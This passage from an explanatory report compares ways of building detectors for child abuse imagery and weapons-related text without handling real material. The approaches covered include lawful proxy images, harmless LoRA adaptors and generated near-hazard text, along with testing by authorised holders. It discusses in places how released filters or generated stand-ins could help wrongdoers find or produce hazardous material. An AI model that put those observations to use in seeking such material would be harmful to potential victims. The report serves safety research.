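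Pretraining on adult content and everyday photographs, before training on the hotline's images, did not help either and lowered accuracy to 87.45%. Replacing the adult content with more of the hotline's images, which had rougher labels, raised accuracy to 90.18%. Gutfeter and colleagues suggest that the definitions differ, since many images in the public set of adult content came from adult videos but were not explicit by the hotline's standard. Frames from one video also tend to repeat each other.

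A Brazilian study, *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), reached a more favourable result. The researchers ran seven models, which others had trained on tasks such as recognising objects, poses, rooms and nudity, on 2,138 images held by the Federal Police, 836 of them illegal. They then trained a small classifier on the numbers the models produced. Their best combination had a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on validation images and 87.0% on a separate test set.

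Some of the drop between the two figures probably arose because the researchers used the validation images to choose the best of the 127 possible combinations of the seven models. On the test set, the classifier missed about one illegal image in six. A single general-purpose image model, used in place of all seven, scored 86.1%, and the 0.9-point gap could easily be chance with roughly 430 test images. However, the lawful parts made the classifier easier for police to interpret, which the researchers consider an important benefit.

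In this study the nudity model alone reached 90.5% on the validation images, which seems to contradict the Polish result. Two differences help to explain this. Ernesto and colleagues trained their small classifier on features of real images, whereas the Polish model in the comparison had seen none. Ernesto and colleagues also used easier negatives. Many were landscapes or ordinary photographs and only 286 were adult pornography, while Gutfeter and colleagues counted 1,206 of their 2,770 non-explicit images as borderline. Ernesto and colleagues warn that the make-up of their dataset may favour nudity detection.

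Some researchers avoid using images. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material (2020)* describes training on file paths, which are the folder and file names under which files are stored. People building such a filter never work with the images and face fewer legal limits on getting training data. Someone still has to establish which paths belong to illegal files, so the exposure falls on investigators who have already seen those files.

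### Building a detector with no real examples

Recent work on image-generating models shows what builders lose when they use no real material. Users can specialise a downloadable image model by adding a small file called a LoRA adaptor, and sharing sites host many of them. A site can't test a suspicious adaptor by generating images with it, because attempting to generate abuse imagery is illegal in several countries, even if the attempt fails.

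Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, used only harmless adaptors and no illegal material in their work at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 300 adaptors on synthetic faces of different apparent ages and 657 on subjects such as birds, textures and plants, then tested whether the numbers in an adaptor's file reveal its subject. A classifier separated adaptors trained on adult, youth and child faces almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. However, the study can't show that the detector would recognise an illegal adaptor, which combines a child's apparent age with sexual content that the training adaptors never contained.

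In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology, and tested their detector on the real target. Authorised organisations gave them access to adaptors specialised for abuse imagery but kept the underlying images. The set included 18 adaptors for one image model, 34 for another and 74 for a third. After training on some of these adaptors, the detector identified all the others.

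When a test detects all 18 adaptors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. For 34 and 74 adaptors, the limits are about 8% and 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues also caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice. For the third model, they could take only 4 measurements per adaptor, compared with 512 for the others, partly because of security constraints around the real adaptors.

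Stand-in data taken from lawful sources also needs checking. Before training their comparison adaptors, Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the image sets through Thorn's screening software to remove any illegal images in the public collections. A builder who downloads a large public set of adult content without screening it could end up possessing the material the stand-in was meant to avoid.

### Testing by an authorised holder

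The Polish and Brazilian studies use the same arrangement, which a weapons agency could copy. A builder trains a filter on lawful material and sends it to an organisation that can legally hold the real material. Staff there run it on an isolated machine and return totals, such as how many hazards it missed and how many harmless items it flagged. The builder revises the filter and sends it back.

The holder's staff still have to label the test material, but the arrangement exposes only people who already do this work, and it adds no new copies. The drawback is that the builder gets poorer information. Gutfeter and colleagues could not look at the illegal images that their model got wrong, suspected that some labels were mistaken, and had to estimate bias from tags. They did notice one kind of false alarm, on everyday photographs, but only because it also occurred on a public dataset that they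 could inspect. Adding harmless training images removed it.

Repeated testing also makes a test set less reliable. A builder who sends 127 versions of a filter and keeps the best will get an inflated score, so the holder should keep some material back for a single final test. Ernesto and colleagues gave the Federal Police a fixed division of the images into training, validation and test sets, so that later groups can compare their results with these.

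A filter trained on real material may also have to stay with whoever holds that material. Coelho and colleagues report that models can often be made to reveal parts of their training data, and that the UK government forbids anyone, even police, to train on its national database of abuse images. Ernesto and colleagues dealt with these problems by training only the small final classifier on real data and not releasing it. Everyone else can use the seven larger models.

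No weapons agency appears to have published a test of a filter on its own documents. In its work with Anthropic, the NNSA checked the labels on model-written prompts, so the published figures measure performance on stand-ins. A test on an agency's own documents would give more information about recall and would disclose less than sharing redacted copies.

### Rebuilding what a stand-in leaves out

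Redacted documents may still reveal dangerous material, because readers can sometimes infer what an agency deleted. A list of indicators contains no such material, but a language model that writes examples to fit the list can produce some.

The filter itself can also expose dangerous material, because anyone who can run O'Brien and colleagues' filter over the same public collection will get the documents they withheld. Publishing the filter while withholding the documents keeps them from casual users, but a well-equipped group could recover them in about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

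Ernesto and colleagues point out that a classifier trained without illegal images would be easy to share. Offenders could then get it too and use it to search for such images.

Someone could use a released filter to search for dangerous text, but a filter trained on dual-use papers finds more dual-use papers, most of which are harmless and easy to find with an ordinary search engine. For a text filter built on published biology, the added danger is probably small. The danger grows as the filter improves, because a filter that could tell working instructions from general discussion would be much more useful to someone looking for those instructions. Builders who improve their stand-ins should therefore expect to have less freedom to release their filters.

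### New hazards from making a stand-in

Collecting published papers creates no new dangerous text, but filter builders usually do more than collect. The rewritten papers in the training data for *Deep Ignorance* add no new facts, but a novice can follow a lecture more easily than a journal article, so a large set of such rewrites could be more useful to a wrongdoer than the originals. When a small model does the rewriting, its mistakes would reduce that usefulness by an unknown amount.

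Near-hazard text clearly fails to reduce the risk, because a helpful-only model asked for realistic answers may write usable ones. The resulting file creates new dangerous material and also concentrates it, sorted and labelled, in one place. It could also cause legal trouble, since the US government classified a weapon design that a student worked out from public sources in 1976 and might treat a usable design from a language model the same way.

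In work on abuse imagery, researchers cannot generate examples, because doing so would itself be an offence. The same concern led Suriyakumar and colleagues to avoid techniques that tune a detector's test inputs for the best results, since the tuning might steer a model into producing illegal images and might count as intent to produce them.

Harmless stand-in data can still wrong the people it depicts. For one experiment, Creţu and colleagues trained models on photographs of a celebrity child, taken from the child's public social media profiles. They later questioned whether posting the photographs publicly amounted to consent, and whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead. They also noted that a model able to reproduce a real child's likeness could harm that child if the model became public.

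### Comparing the stand-ins

The table shows how each kind of stand-in affects the risk. The last row covers the lawful parts used in work on abuse imagery.

| Stand-in | Who still sees real material | What a leak would disclose | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Nobody during training; experts, if anyone tests recall | A reading list chosen by specialists | Others use the list, or the filter, to find more |
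| Substitute subject | Nobody | Nothing about the hazard | Harm to people who appear in the data |
| Redacted documents | Agency staff who redact | Genuine text with gaps | Readers recover the deleted details |
| Indicator list | Agency staff who write the list and check results | The signs an agency looks for | Examples written from the list become hazardous |
| Near-hazard text | Nobody at first, but reviewers may meet usable text | Whatever the generator wrote | New dangerous text, already sorted |
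| Lawful parts of abuse imagery | Hotline or police staff who label and test | Lawful images, or models trained on them | Offenders use a shared classifier to search |

Training on a substitute subject looks safest partly because it doesn't produce a filter for the dangerous subject. It postpones contact with real material, because whoever later adapts the method will need labels for text on the dangerous subject.

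Published papers rank next in reducing risk. They remove staff exposure and most legal liability during training, and their remaining risks are modest because the contents are public. Near-hazard text reduces risk the least. A builder who uses it doesn't have to acquire secret documents, but may end up with a file that needs the same protection.

These comparisons assume that the builder would otherwise have collected real material, but many would not have. A university group with no prospect of receiving weapons documents adds risk, usually a small amount, rather than reducing it when it assembles 24,000 dual-use papers or generates a large set of imitations. The filter has to work well enough to justify that risk. An agency that already holds the documents adds little risk by testing someone else's filter on them, so this is the least risky way to learn whether a filter built on stand-ins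 catches real material.
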